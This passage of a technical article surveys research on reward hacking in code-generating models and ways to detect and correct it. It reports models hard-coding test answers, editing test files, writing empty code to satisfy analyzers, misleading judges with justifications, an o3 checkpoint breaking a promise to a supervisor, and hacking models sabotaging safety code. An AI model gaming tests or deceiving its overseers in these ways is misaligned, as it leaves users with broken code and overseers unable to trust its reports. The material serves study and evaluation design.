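An extreme case of gaming occurs when the reward measures only quality. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found in early experiments that a model trained this way produced empty programs or nothing but comments, because code that does nothing contains no faults. They then combined the two signals:

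$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

Here r_quality is 1 if static analysis finds no problem and 0 otherwise, r_tests is the share of tests passed, and α sets the balance between the two. Code that fails to run gets a reward of −1. The researchers trained models on general programming problems, where the analysis checked for missing or inconsistent type information, and on database tasks, where it checked for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run their own database commands.

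The table gives the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward used in RL | General problems: passed all tests | General problems: no finding | Database tasks: passed all tests | Database tasks: no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 64.7% | 88.2% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 87.1% | 5.9% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 63.5% | 100% |
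| Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 85.9% | 100% |

The tests-only result on the database tasks is an example of a reward-driven habit. RL raised the share of correct programs by 22 points, but the share without an SQL injection finding fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The analysis was not part of that run's reward, so training did not reward the model for gaming it. The test set contained only 85 tasks, but the two smaller models also showed large falls.

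Adding the quality score removed the findings with almost no loss of correctness for this model. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost more correctness on a third set of tasks, which covered other security flaws. On those tasks, 58.5% of its programs were correct with the combined reward, against 73.2% with tests only. The same detectors supplied both the reward and the final quality scores, so the near-perfect figures may overstate the improvement. For example, adding type information can satisfy a type checker without making a program easier to maintain.

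Another weakness of the sum is that, with equal weights, a clean program that fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a program that passes them all but isn't clean. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared several combined rewards and found that scores for format and syntax rose quickly and then levelled off, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. It concludes that such additions help early in training but need careful weighting, or the model may improve its total reward without writing correct code more often.

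### Ranking only the solutions that pass

A developer can avoid paying for clean but useless code by comparing quality only among solutions that pass. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, did this with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from Xiaomi with 310 billion parameters. Another model, trained as a grader, receives all 16 rollouts on a task, together with the project and the test results. It can inspect files and run its own checks. It scores each passing solution from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

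- how well the approach suits the problem (30% of the score)
- precision (25%)
- making only the necessary changes (20%)
- avoiding side effects (15%)
- consistency with the rest of the project (10%)

The listed signs of poor precision include "redundant fallback logic", which is similar to the needless catch-all. The grader then ranks the solutions, and each gets a factor f between 0.2 and 1.

The factors decide how the passing solutions share the credit. Dong and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so every passing solution would normally get an advantage of 1 − R̄, where R̄ is the share of rollouts that passed. They change this to:

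$$A_i^{\star} = (1-\bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

Here f̄ is the average factor among the passing solutions. Suppose four of eight versions of `get_price` pass, so each would get an advantage of 0.5. If their factors are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their advantages become 0.74, 0.67, 0.44 and 0.15. The total is still 2, and the failed versions keep their −0.5. Even the worst passing version gets a positive advantage, so the model never learns that failing is better than passing with clumsy code.

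In the easier invented example, code with a catch-all passes 53% of the time and plain code 50%. A grader that recognised every catch-all would have to give that code a factor about 11% lower to cancel its advantage. The method can do much less on hard tasks, because often only one solution in a group passes and there is no other pass to split the credit with. If half of the 16 rollouts in a group pass 5% of the time and the other half 2%, about three quarters of the groups with any pass have only one.

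In this experiment, training with the grader improved the code without reducing test success. After 28 training steps, the model trained with the grader solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, against 50.2% for a model trained on test results alone. That gap overstates the benefit, because the comparison model's score had fallen from 58.5% at step 20. On SWE-bench Pro, the comparison model levelled off at about 59%, while the model trained with the grader kept improving, to 62.5%.

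Claude Opus 5, which was not the grader in these runs, rated the final code from both models on 30 DeepSWE tasks without being told which model wrote it. The model trained with the ranking averaged 4.03, and the one trained without it averaged 3.70. Claude Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the grader, so the scores show that the model learned what the grader rewarded, but not whether programmers would find its code easier to maintain. Dong and colleagues did not count needless fallbacks separately.

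Reducing the credit for poor solutions without giving it to better ones worked badly. Penalties for failure then outweighed rewards for success, and the average training rollout grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 steps. The DeepSWE score fell from 56.5% to 48.8% between steps 18 and 20, then partly recovered. A developer who adds a penalty for catch-alls should therefore check how it affects the balance of rewards and penalties across all solutions, not only the flagged ones.

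Grading also takes time. Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds to grade each group in an early version, and the specially trained grader took about 600. Running the grader while other rollouts were still in progress reduced the delay this added.

### When the penalised code is right

All these methods can remove error handling that a program needs. The backup script from earlier is a simple case:

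```python
def back_up(paths, destination):
    failed = []
    for path in paths:
        try:
            shutil.copy2(path, destination)
        except OSError as error:
            failed.append((path, error))
    return failed
```

Penalising every `try` block would lower the reward for this code, even though the handler is useful here. Without it, the first unreadable file would stop the loop and the later files would not be backed up.

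The earlier test with an unreadable file would protect the handler, because failing it loses the whole reward, while the penalty subtracts only 0.055. Without such a test, the penalty is the only signal and training would favour the version that stops, so a blanket rule does the most damage where the tests are weakest. Moran's finding that tests cover error handling less than other code suggests that such tests would often be missing.

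A narrower rule would flag only handlers that catch every exception and return a constant. It would still flag the faulty `get_price` but not the backup script. However, it would also penalise a handler that web servers often need at their outermost level, which logs any unexpected error and returns a fixed "internal server error" page so that one bad request does not stop the server for everyone. A rubric could make an exception for this handler if the judging model is given enough of the project to tell where the function is in the server.

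An average false-alarm rate can hide this kind of harm. Suppose one in ten outputs without the habit contains a handler the program needs, and the detector flags half of those outputs but no others without the habit. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%, as in the break-even example, but the detector flags necessary handlers almost as often as needless ones (50% against 60%). The model would learn to avoid error handling almost everywhere. The programmers who label examples for the detector should therefore include many necessary handlers, and the developer should measure false alarms on those separately.

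## Whether a correction carries over to other settings

A developer applies any correction, whether preference pairs, better tests or a penalty, to particular tasks, but people use the model for many others. Suppose a developer collects several thousand pairs like the two versions of `get_price`, all from short chat requests. After training, the model adds a needless catch-all to 2% of its chat answers, down from 50%. When the same model works as an agent in the shop's full code base, it may still do so half the time.

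The preference pairs are equally consistent with a model that leaves out needless handlers everywhere and one that leaves them out only in chat. If RL on agent tasks still rewards the catch-all handler, a model that keeps the habit for those tasks gets more reward. With the invented pass rates used earlier, it passes 53% of its agent tasks instead of 50%, and reviewers in chat are just as satisfied. The model can easily learn to distinguish the two settings, because agent tasks contain tool calls, file listings and test output that chat requests lack.

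### Models that behave well in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reported a correction that worked in some contexts and failed in others. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, models that had learned to hack coding benchmarks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) add in *Conditional misalignment* that one model still misbehaved in certain contexts after later RL from human feedback.

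Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar effect in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. After the full 10,000, only about 0.1% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 0.41% when the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. The remaining problem was small, but testing with the standard questions revealed almost none of it.

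Mixing the two kinds of data in one training set left a much larger problem. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt, but less than 0.4% of the time without it. The cue need not involve code. In another experiment, the researchers mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with harmless recipes for other food. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

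These experiments measured broad misbehaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) looked at coding hacks directly. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, example answers, and RL in which another model judged whether answers followed the rules.

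The trained models then hacked less on other short text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". But they hacked about as often as the original model on Impossible-SWEbench, a set of software tasks whose tests contradict the request, so that only a hack can pass. The rule had not carried over to coding agents, even though no RL had yet rewarded the models for hacking.

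Penalizing hacking in one coding task can reduce it in others. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered with the files in the Countdown-Code puzzle. With larger penalties, the model also copied expected answers less often on ordinary programming problems it had not trained on. The rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on harder problems from LeetCode. The HumanEval rate was still well above the 3% measured before this training. The penalty applied while the model was learning to hack, so the experiment shows that prevention can carry over, and prevention may be easier than removing a settled habit.

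### When behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader

Preference training can also work for the wrong reason. A model might leave out catch-alls because it has learned that its current grader dislikes them, and go back to writing them when it expects a different grader. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs:

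1. They generated two opposing collections of documents, including news articles, style guides and internal memos. For error handling, one collection describes a grader that rewards code which catches exceptions and returns a fallback, and users who prefer code that fails at once. The other reverses the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each collection, with about 20 million tokens per copy.
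3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate. The documents must also describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want, because in early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

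Let p_G be the rate of a style in the copy trained on documents in which the grader wants it and the other party does not, and p_D its rate in the other copy. The main measure is the difference between their log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

Suppose 70% of the programs catch exceptions when the grader supposedly wants this, and 30% do when users want it and the grader does not. The gap in log-odds is then 0.85 − (−0.85), or about 1.7. A negative gap would mean that the model followed users' preferences over the grader's.

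Højmark and colleagues applied the method to the four o3 checkpoints mentioned earlier, from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. They averaged the gap over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices: error handling, quotation marks, and whether to build lists with a loop or a one-line list comprehension. The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gap changed little.

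Across these checkpoints, beliefs about the grader increasingly influenced coding style, including error handling. This increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent on an agentic coding benchmark. There was little sign that error handling itself became more common during the run.

Training a model to hack had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL on coding tasks to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that edited the test files. On short Python tasks, switching the documents moved the original model's rate of using list comprehensions towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version that hacked. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding changes were 2 and 15 points. Højmark and colleagues report the same trend for defensive error handling.

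The effect extended beyond style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

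A reward-seeking model may learn from new human judgements mainly what the grader prefers. Training on pairs in which reviewers reject needless catch-alls would then change its code in tasks like those the reviewers judged, but in an agent task with a test suite, the model might still write whatever it expects the tests to reward. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about alignment training in general, but did not test it with preference data on a coding habit. A developer could test it by running their comparison before and after the preference training. If the catch-all rate fell but still shifted just as much with the documents, the habit would still depend on the model's beliefs about the grader.

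The evidence has several limits. The finding that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from intermediate checkpoints of a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The implanted beliefs are false, and models did not always recall them while coding. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party correctly. It did less well on a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four evaluations.

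### Tying the habit to a prompt

Inoculation prompting takes advantage of context-dependence. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before releasing the model. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, training does less to make the model behave that way without it. For code fitted to visible tests, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to write code that works only on the provided test case. For `get_price`, the instruction could be "If anything fails, catch the error and return a default."

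Wichers and colleagues studied the method only in supervised fine-tuning, but Khalifa and colleagues tried it during RL. They told two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, that they could pass by overriding the checking function. Both models hacked in nearly 100% of training rollouts, but they almost never did so once the researchers removed the instruction. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered.

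Forbidding the hack did not work well either. A strict warning against tampering quickly reduced hacking, but the model's honest success rate fell to zero. With a milder warning, the honest success rate settled near 40%. With a penalty for tampering, it recovered and kept improving, so the penalty was the better choice during RL for a hack that a program can detect exactly.

Inoculation leaves the behaviour in the model. Africa and Holmes (2026) demonstrated this in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning three models on examples that included hard-coded test answers, using a version of inoculation that also mixes in clean examples. They then measured how often the models hard-coded answers to new problems, both under ordinary prompts and when a user typed the training instruction or something close to it.

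| Model | No inoculation, ordinary prompts | Inoculated, ordinary prompts | Inoculated, instruction typed | Original model, instruction typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

Inoculation kept hard-coding to about 5% under ordinary prompts, so it protected most users. When the prompt included the instruction to hard-code, the inoculated Qwen and OLMo models did so about twice as often as the original models. Gemma already followed that instruction nearly every time before training.

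Africa and Holmes's method replaces the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type, and deletes that token before release. When the English instruction was typed, the rate of the behaviour fell to 29.7% for Qwen and 10.4% for OLMo, but only to 73.7% for Gemma. They conclude that their method also hides the behaviour, but behind an input that users cannot reach. Gradient routing instead directs what a model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters, which the developer then deletes. It reduced OLMo's rate to 5.0%, but OLMo then wrote correct code for 49.9% of problems, compared with 60.3% after ordinary inoculation.

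A prompt can also bring the behaviour back by accident. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompts "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" each later brought back some of the broader misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and found misaligned answers even when they prompted the model to be "maximally truth-seeking".

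The researchers' most extreme case involved training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a request used a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers to such requests. The researchers inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one model, while seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers when they had no system prompt. In the nine successful cases, restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also produced substantial rates. The wording of the inoculation prompt matters a great deal, because with a different one the behaviour returned only under very similar wording.

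A coding habit may be especially easy to trigger by accident. Users rarely tell a model that it is evil, but they often ask for code that is "robust" or "handles errors gracefully", which comes close to permitting catch-all error handlers. This is a conjecture, because the published cases do not include needless error handling.

RL may carry less of this risk than fine-tuning on another model's answers, because RL uses on-policy data, meaning outputs from the model being trained. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, to give wrong answers to trivia questions. One version was trained on its own wrong answers and another on answers from Qwen3-32B. When given the exact training prompt and unrelated questions, the first version gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt produced no misaligned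 responses in the first version. In another test, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so developers cannot count on the benefit.

Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on large models, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found the technique substantially reduced broader misalignment in Anthropic's production RL. But Africa and Holmes note that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking itself in RL.

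*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of an RL prompt that asks the model to hack whenever it can and explains that this will help developers find weak environments. Documents that merely present hacking as acceptable are not a substitute for such a prompt. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary of the findings, these documents did not prevent broader misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

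Recontextualisation, a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), also changes the prompt between stages. Africa and Holmes describe it as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them under prompts that permit it. For `get_price`, the model would write the function under an instruction not to hide errors, then be trained on that function under an instruction that allows hiding them. Training would favour the plain version even where the prompt permits the catch-all. With inoculation, by contrast, the model writes more catch-alls during training.

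### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

Inoculation works only if the habit stays tied to the training prompt, but a rewarded quirk can spread to other prompts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed a larger increase, concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses using that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

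To find the cause, OpenAI compared RL outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A developer could look for the source of catch-alls in the same way, by checking which part of the reward favours solutions that contain them.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many of these words in the supervised fine-tuning data. It describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, which reinforces the quirk. The same loop could spread a catch-all.

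Inoculation and the Nerdy training both rewarded a behaviour under a special prompt, but their results differed. One possible reason is that the Nerdy prompt contained an instruction to use playful language but no mention of goblins, so it only partly accounted for the goblins. Wichers and colleagues recommend testing several candidate instructions before training and choosing the one that best elicits the unwanted behaviour. By that reasoning, a general instruction such as "write production-quality code" would be a poor inoculation against catch-alls.

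OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data that contained them. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, which OpenAI attributes to retiring the personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions. It gives no figures for a model trained from the start with the corrected reward and data, so its account provides better evidence of the cause than of whether the correction works.

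### Preference training before, during or after RL

To test whether RL can undo an earlier correction, Khursheed and colleagues took the models they had trained never to game an evaluation and ran RL on them in coding environments that could be hacked. The same RL raised the original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, another benchmark with contradictory tests, from 3% of tasks to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to hack, but they still hacked about half as often as the original on the short writing tasks, so part of the correction persisted outside the tasks that had rewarded hacking.

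A low habit rate before RL does little to prevent the habit from growing during RL. In Countdown-Code, the models that learned to hack after fine-tuning on a few hacks started RL with a hack rate near zero and began to exploit the check within 100 steps. Their habit had never been corrected, but a corrected model with the same low rate could start hacking again during RL if some trace of the habit remained.

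Other corrections have lasted longer. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which the effects of training against scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's) weakened only slightly during later RL for capabilities. They suggest the effects may have lasted because the later RL did not reward the opposite behaviour. If so, it would be better to repair the tests before relying on preference data. But a correction may not last even if later RL doesn't reward the opposite behaviour. The researchers had also taught their models to favour certain cheeses and American companies. The preference for the cheeses mostly survived further RL, while the preference for American companies often faded, even when the RL did not oppose it.

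Khursheed and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training so that the correction never stopped. They devoted about a quarter of each RL step to questions about the rules and rewarded answers that followed them. The models hacked coding tasks just as much as they did without these questions. Some of the questions concerned gaming a metric, but all were single-turn conversations, while the hacking took place in agent tasks with many steps. The researchers think that rewarding rule-following inside agent tasks, or using more of this training, might work better. They studied only one model, and all their coding environments could be hacked, which is a harsher test than a normal mix of tasks.

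Preference training after RL avoids immediate pressure from the tests, but the GPT-4o experiment shows that a late correction can leave some of the problem in contexts that resemble the original training. The order also matters less if a developer continues RL from the corrected model or uses its outputs to train the next one. Some developers start addressing the problem before RL. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, lists alignment data in mid-training among its measures against reward hacking, along with cleaner environments and instructions not to retrieve existing solutions.

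These results support collecting at least some of the preference pairs on needless catch-all handlers from long agent tasks and continuing to train on them during RL. Such pairs take longer to judge because a reviewer may have to read several files to decide whether a handler is necessary. A developer could save time by showing the reviewer only the changed function and the code that calls it, while giving the model the full task history during training.

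## How to tell whether the habit is gone

A benchmark that only runs tests cannot show that a correction worked. Training rewarded the habit because the original tests didn't detect its harm, and similar tests in a benchmark won't detect it either. The score can even fall as the code improves. In the earlier example, where catch-alls help faulty code pass, removing them could lower the score by up to three points.

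More demanding tests shrink this blind spot. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of each feature alone, such as joining two database tables. Hidden tests combined the features, as real users would. Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43–48 points lower on the hidden ones. Instead of a working compiler, another agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The largest gaps grew with program size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, although an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would also produce a gap.

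### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

For outright cheating, researchers can build tasks that no honest solution passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing existing tests to contradict the request, and Khursheed and colleagues used the two resulting benchmarks. In one version of the tasks, a single expected value is wrong, for example 3 where the correct count is 2. In the other, the tests require two incompatible results. The instructions tell the agent to follow the request and leave the tests alone, so any pass is cheating and the ideal score is 0%. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench.

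GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with incompatible results, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value. Stricter instructions cut its rate on short problems with incompatible results from 92% to 1%. Letting it stop and ask for human help cut its rate on SWE-bench tasks with incompatible results from 54% to 9%. A cheating rate therefore depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model. These results cover models from 2025, and one of the three researchers works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

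*EvilGenie* mostly uses problems that an agent can solve honestly. Nine of its 154 problems turned out to have tests that reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. On the other 145, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On the nine faulty problems, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%, respectively. Impossible tasks thus show how a model behaves when honest work cannot succeed, and models cheat much more often on them than on ordinary tasks.

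Anthropic runs its own test with impossible coding problems and reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases. The figures below come from two secondary accounts. *Section 4a* is an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and AllThings.How is a website that covered Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheating rate, no added prompt | Cheating rate, prompt against hacking |
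|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the rate of the habit fell by two thirds with a prompt forbidding it but stayed the same without one. Opus 4.7 apparently follows the instruction better, but users who never give that instruction see no benefit. A developer should therefore measure a habit both with and without such a prompt.

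Such figures also need checking. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results in its system card for Claude Opus 4, more than three months after publishing the card. A year later, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

### A definition that two readers can apply

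Impossible tasks do not work for needless error handling, because code with and without the habit can pass the same fair tests. Someone has to decide which handlers are needless, and that requires a written definition. One possibility is:

*An output shows the habit if it responds to a failure by continuing with a value that the calling code cannot tell from a real result, unless the request or the project calls for that value.*

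To test the definition, two programmers can label the same outputs separately. The share of outputs on which they agree is misleading when the habit is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each programmer labels 10% of outputs as having the habit, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. By comparison, when two models reviewed Rajan's suspect patches for wrong fixes, they agreed on 79% and kappa was 0.58. If kappa is low, the programmers can discuss the disputed cases, sharpen the definition and try again on new outputs.

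As in the dose-response experiment, the tasks should come from held-out projects and include some that need error handling. They should also resemble what users ask for, including long agent tasks in large projects. The developer can then report the habit rate along with the share of tasks solved and the share of necessary handlers the model left out. The other two measures are needed because a model that writes empty functions or never catches an error also has a habit rate of zero.

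### The same handler in two places

Suppose the shop's product page also shows a list of related items, which comes from a separate service:

```python
def related_items(service, item_id):
    try:
        return service.related(item_id)
    except Exception:
        logger.exception("related items failed")
        return []
```

The project's instructions require the product page to load even if this service is down. An empty list does no harm here, and the log records the failure. Almost the same handler in `get_price` lets customers get the product for free.

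**Pattern search.** The earlier static rule, which matches `except Exception` blocks that return a constant, flags both `related_items` and `get_price`. Exempting handlers that write to a log would stop it from flagging `related_items`, but it would also miss a version of `get_price` that logs the error and still returns 0. The rule also misses defaults supplied without an `except` line.

People can correct for both kinds of error by reading the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest. Suppose the search flags 150 of 1,000 outputs, and programmers confirm the habit in 120 of them. They then read 100 of the 850 unflagged outputs and find four more cases, which suggests about 34 among all 850. The estimated habit rate is (120 + 34)/1,000, or 15.4%. Because this estimate rests partly on just four cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 20%.

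To test by fault injection, the evaluator can break the database and the related-items service, then run the product page and the checkout. This catches a made-up price however the model wrote the code. The evaluator must first decide what should happen after each failure. Here, the checkout should report an error, and the product page should load without related items. The test should also accept any reasonable way of doing this. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change. For example, a test that accepts only a `ConnectionError` would reject code that raises a clearer error of its own.

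If the developer rewarded the model during training for handling injected faults, the evaluation needs to use different faults. A model trained on broken connections might handle those correctly but still return 0 when the database sends a malformed reply.

**Model judges and human reviewers** cannot tell whether a function shows the habit by reading the function alone. They also need the request, the project's instructions and the code that uses the result. With these, they can see that the checkout multiplies the price by a quantity, while the product page simply leaves out an empty list.

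### Checking a model judge against people

Published results on model judges differ widely. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the problems with sound tests and missed none of the cheating that people had confirmed there, but the whole sample contained only 12 confirmed cases. People read the solutions that at least one detection method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so the study could easily have overlooked cheating that every method missed.

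Zhong and colleagues had a firmer basis for comparison because every pass on an impossible task is a cheat. Their judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent was asked to stop using outdated names for database settings. It wrote code that gave priority to an outdated name, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted its justification of "backward compatibility". A comment that calls a catch-all "graceful degradation" might mislead a judge in the same way, so an evaluator could compare verdicts on the same code with and without its comments.

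The judge should not have been used in training. Wong and colleagues found that a model that evades one judge can also evade others, so even a new judge should be checked on the corrected model's own output.

If a judge flags a share q of outputs, catches a share d of real cases and wrongly flags a share a of the rest, the estimated habit rate is:

$$h = \frac{q-a}{d-a}$$

Suppose the judge catches 60% of cases (d) and wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs (a). Before training it flags 16% of outputs, which gives a habit rate of 20%. The model then learns in training to write the same fault in a form that the judge catches only 10% of the time. The true rate is still 20%, but the judge now flags 6% of outputs. With the old values of d and a, the formula gives a habit rate of 1.8%, and the correction appears to have worked. Programmers would find the error if they labelled a fresh sample from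 the corrected model and measured d and a again.

### Blind review by maintainers

Maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, can judge whether code suits it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches from AI models. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted or rejected each one and gave their main reason for any rejection.

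METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks therefore scores 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the share of tasks on which the patches passed the tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

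The reasons for rejecting patches included code that did not fix the problem, code that broke something else and poor code quality. GPT-5's patches were noticeably worse in quality than those from Anthropic's models. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality, which a benchmark based on tests alone would largely have missed. METR did not count needless error handling separately.

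The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, versus more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison that used 18 tasks and METR's own reviewers. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A developer could use the same design to test for a single habit. Maintainers would review patches the model wrote before and after the correction, mixed together and unlabelled, and mark whether each error handler is necessary. One overall verdict per patch may be unreliable, since maintainers approved only 68% of the code that their own projects had merged.

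### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that a correction reduced the habit rate from p₁ = 20% to p₂ = 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power), with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of tasks for each model is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 196$$

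The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 tasks per model, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Giving both models the same tasks is more efficient. If the correction removes the habit on 12% of tasks and introduces it on 2%, the net fall is still ten points, but about 108 tasks are enough to detect it. Repeated attempts at one task, like repeated human judgements on one task, provide less information than the same number spread across different tasks.

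An inaccurate judge increases the number of tasks needed to detect a change. With the judge described above, before its accuracy drops, a true fall in the habit's rate from 20% to 10% appears as a fall from 16% to 10.5%. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 590 separate tasks per model.

Showing that a habit has almost disappeared takes hundreds of runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. About 300 clean runs therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If one case turns up, the developer needs 473 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. If the judge catches only 60% of cases, the developer needs about 500 runs with no detected cases.

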